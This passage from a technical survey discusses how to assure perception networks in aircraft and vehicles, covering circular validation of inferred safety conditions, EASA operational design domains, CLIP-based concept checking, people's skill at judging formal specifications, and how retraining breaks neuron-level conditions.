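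A condition is circular when engineers fit it and validate it on the same data, which makes P(F and C) look smaller than it is. Suppose 10 of 200 test flights fail, and a program tries 1,000 candidate conditions that are unrelated to the failures, each true on a random 30% of flights. A candidate is false on all ten failed flights with probability $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so about 28 candidates will appear to rule out failure. Each of them is true on about 60 of the test flights, but the real failure rate among flights that satisfy it is still 5%. On 60 new flights that satisfied such a condition, the chance of seeing no failure would be only about 5%.

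DaRePC's conformance figures have this fault, and the remedy in both cases is to test the finished condition on new data. Setting aside a random share of the images for validation isn't enough if images from the same flight are in both sets, because near-copies of the validation images will then have been used to choose the condition.

Li and colleagues point out that their safety theorem seems circular, because a perception contract has to hold in every state the aircraft can reach, but engineers use the contract to work out which states those are. The paper avoids this by starting from a very rough region that certainly contains all the reachable states. Engineers can then use a contract that holds throughout this region to prove a much tighter limit on where the aircraft goes. The argument would be circular only if the rough region depended on that tighter limit.

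### Operating conditions in official guidance

Regulators already ask manufacturers to state the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for this at two levels. The operational domain lists the conditions under which the whole system should function as intended. The operational design domain refines these conditions for the learned component, adding the detail its developers need. EASA notes that aviation engineers already record operating conditions, but less formally than AI-based systems require.

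The operational design domain determines which data developers select, collect and prepare for training, and which data they monitor in operation. EASA says datasets can't be good enough unless this domain is defined correctly and completely. But the *Concept Paper* describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on defining these domains, and proposes a framework for this.

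EASA (2026) summarised its approach in a discussion paper for the heads of aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Under this approach, applicants should provide evidence that the system works safely within its declared operational domain. The paper suggests that authorities ask where the boundaries of the domain lie, what the system should not be used for, whether the validation covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will detect data drift, meaning a change in the inputs after deployment. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a third issue of the *Concept Paper* in June 2026.

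Road vehicles have similar rules. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A parallel set of global rules requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft of those rules also required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley.

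The self-driving car and aircraft industries tend to describe operational design domains differently. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the scenarios used for self-driving cars with its own approach for aircraft, which defines a domain by the parameters of the data. An inferred condition fits more easily into a domain defined by parameters. DaRePC's map of safe light conditions, for instance, is already a set of allowed values for two parameters.

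In all these frameworks, the manufacturer declares a domain and then gathers evidence inside it. An inferred condition can show that the declared domain is too wide, so that the manufacturer removes the unsafe part before certification. It can also be a step in the safety case, where P(not C) is the share of operation inside the declared domain for which the condition is false.

### Why a neuron condition doesn't describe the weather

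Engineers state a domain in terms such as visibility, the sun's position and distance from the runway, whereas verifiers work with pixels or neurons. Suppose a verifier proves that a landing network's estimate stays within 2 metres of a stated value whenever neurons 4 and 17 are on and neuron 30 is off. To find out whether this covers an approach in light fog, a designer has to obtain an image of such an approach, run the network as far as the layer containing those neurons and check their states. The designer cannot calculate these states from the density of the fog without a model of the fog, the runway and the camera.

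The designer can render thousands of foggy images and count how many satisfy the condition. If 97% do, that is useful evidence about fog, but only a statistical estimate that depends on the renderer. The proof covers only the images that satisfy the condition, and the other 3% could include every image from a particular runway.

A neuron condition is easier to use in flight than a limit on fog, because the network computes the neurons' values anyway. But the system can check it only after the camera takes the picture. A pilot can use a limit on fog to choose between two airports before take-off, whereas if a neuron condition becomes false 60 metres above the runway, there is only time to abandon the landing.

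Conditions on a few physical inputs mostly avoid this problem. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can directly compare a box of distances, angles and speeds with the situations in which the drone will fly. Rules that link neurons to named features, such as a visible centre line, also help describe neurons in terms an engineer uses, but their precision and recall are too uneven to support a guarantee.

### Vision-language models as a link

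Some researchers try to bridge the gap with vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP turns an image and a caption into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores how well the two fit by measuring how similar their embeddings are. Researchers can then train a map from another vision network's embeddings to CLIP's. The map lets them match words such as "metallic" or "rectangular" to directions in that network's embedding space, so an engineer can check whether the network represents those concepts when it classifies an image as a truck.

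*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces a language for writing such statements in a form that a program can check, and tries it on a ResNet image classifier. It shows that proofs are possible even for models as large as ResNet and CLIP, but the properties, though expressed in readable words, held only in small regions, much like proofs about the neighbourhood of a single image. Many of the violations came from noise in the region being checked and didn't necessarily reveal a fault in the classifier. Even a perfect proof would be about what CLIP associates with "metallic", which can differ from whether the object is made of metal.

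Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a longer chain from English requirements to images. The paper was part of the research track at FormaliSE 2026, a conference on formal methods in software engineering. One half of the proposal, REACT, turns requirements into logic:

1. A large language model rewrites a requirement in restricted English, whose grammar allows only one meaning per sentence. Since the original may be ambiguous, it produces several candidates.
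2. The tool finds example runs on which the candidates disagree, and the engineer accepts or rejects each run until one candidate remains.
3. Another tool translates this candidate into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

The other half, SemaLens, connects the logic to images. In the paper's example, a NASA rover on a path must keep moving until it reaches a traffic cone. The formula for this requirement has two basic statements, "on path" and "cone encounter". CLIP compares each camera image with a caption for each statement, and a statement counts as true if the similarity is above 0.4. A monitor then checks the formula against the sequence of images and reports success from the third image on.

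The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no error rates for the 0.4 threshold. In the example, the requirement's meaning can also change between steps. The rover must reach the cone, but an image may match a caption about a cone when the cone is merely in view. Until the run ends, the monitor also can't distinguish a stuck rover from one that is still on its way, because the requirement sets no deadline.

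The failure bound would also have to account for CLIP's mistakes. If CLIP wrongly reports that a condition holds on 2% of landings, the proof doesn't apply to those landings. CLIP got about 2% of the pictures wrong in the Prophecy study of cars and trucks, and fog or glare may be harder to recognise.

Mavridou and colleagues suggest a less risky use, which is to measure how well a set of test images covers the operational design domain. Engineers could use CLIP to count the images that match "fog" or "dusk" and see which conditions they had barely tested. Errors in these counts would distort the test plan, but no proof would depend on them.

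*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for the same kind of limit, treating foundation models as constrained assistants whose results someone can check independently. Similarly, EASA says an AI tool may need no qualification, or formal approval, if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on unverified output for a safety-related activity, the tool should have a level of qualification that matches the risk. By this standard, REACT's candidates are easier to justify than SemaLens's verdicts during operation because an engineer checks the candidates, though this depends on the engineer being able to do so.

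### Whether people can judge a formal specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, could judge what a specification guarantees. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. This closely resembles asking whether a condition is sound. Each person judged 30 cases, with the specifications shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and earned more for correct answers.

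Accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English text. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

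The game was new to everyone and the training was short, so engineers who know their own system might do better. But the specifications, with at most 49 symbols, were much simpler than those of a real aircraft. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

In a follow-up paper, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Accuracy was 65% and didn't differ significantly between people who had active learning, people who also got feedback, and people who had neither. The teaching therefore doesn't explain why these participants did better than the first group.

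The tendency to approve also appears with ordinary code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions that a language model had written. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

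Such errors are easy to miss. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. The postcondition compares only numbers with different values, when it should compare numbers at different positions, so it rejects the correct answer for the list [2, 2]. Plain English comments gave no overall benefit. Misleading comments made people less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than they were with no comment.

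Careful review can work much better. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that one of its authors, who had experience with the proof language Lean, checked formal specifications for 300 programming problems. The reviewer compared each part with the written description, and recorded an error only if a test case exposed it and a corrected version passed the tests. The review found 21 of the 22 confirmed errors, and a proof found the other. Both methods may have missed other errors, so the true detection rate may be lower. Still, searching for a test case that breaks a specification is a very different task from deciding whether the specification looks right.

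It may also help to ask people about single runs. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program for users who know what they want but can't write it in logic. For example, a user accepts a run in which a robot picks up a parcel and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. The program keeps the formulas that fit these labels, finds a run that satisfies some of them but not others, and asks the user about it. REACT uses the same idea. Siu and colleagues reanalysed earlier data that gives some support for asking about single runs, since people who did this did better than the capture-the-flag players. But those people had training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three, so the comparison is rough.

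These results also matter for expert approval of inferred conditions, as with ACAS Xu, because approval is weak evidence if people tend to approve wrong specifications too. A simple check would be to mix in some conditions known to be false and count how many the experts reject.

### What retraining does to a neuron condition

A condition such as "neuron 12 is on" refers to a position in one particular network. Retraining changes the weights, so neuron 12 may no longer play the same role, even if the network's behaviour stays exactly the same. In the four-neuron network, "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off" guarantees class 1. Suppose a retrained network computes the same function, but with the positions of $v_1$ and $v_2$ swapped. The condition now holds on the inputs where $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, and the network assigns all of them to class 2. A monitor that still used the old condition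 would wrongly guarantee class 1 on every one of these inputs, without raising an error.

When developers retrain only some layers, part of the old result can still hold. The proof for "$v_1$ on, $v_2$ off" uses only the weights after the first layer. If $v_1$ is positive and $v_2$ is zero, then $v_3$ is on and $v_4$ is off, whatever inputs produced those values. If developers retrain only the first layer, the condition remains sound, but different inputs satisfy it, so the engineer has to measure P(not C) again. If they retrain only the later layers, the same inputs satisfy the condition, but the engineer needs a new proof that the property holds for those inputs.

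Some proofs depend on earlier weights too. The condition "$v_3$ on" also guarantees class 1, but only because the weights before $v_3$ and $v_4$ prevent both from being on together. Changing those weights can invalidate the proof, even if everything after $v_3$ and $v_4$ stays the same.

A limit on fog or on an aircraft's speed keeps its meaning when the network is retrained, although engineers have to check again that the new network is safe within it. The weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid as long as the controller and the model of the aircraft stay the same. Engineers only have to re-estimate how often the new network violates it.

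EASA lists model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to, and its assurance requirements include configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. For a neuron condition, a simple safeguard is to store a checksum of the network's weights with the condition and prevent the monitor from starting if the checksum doesn't match the weights in use.
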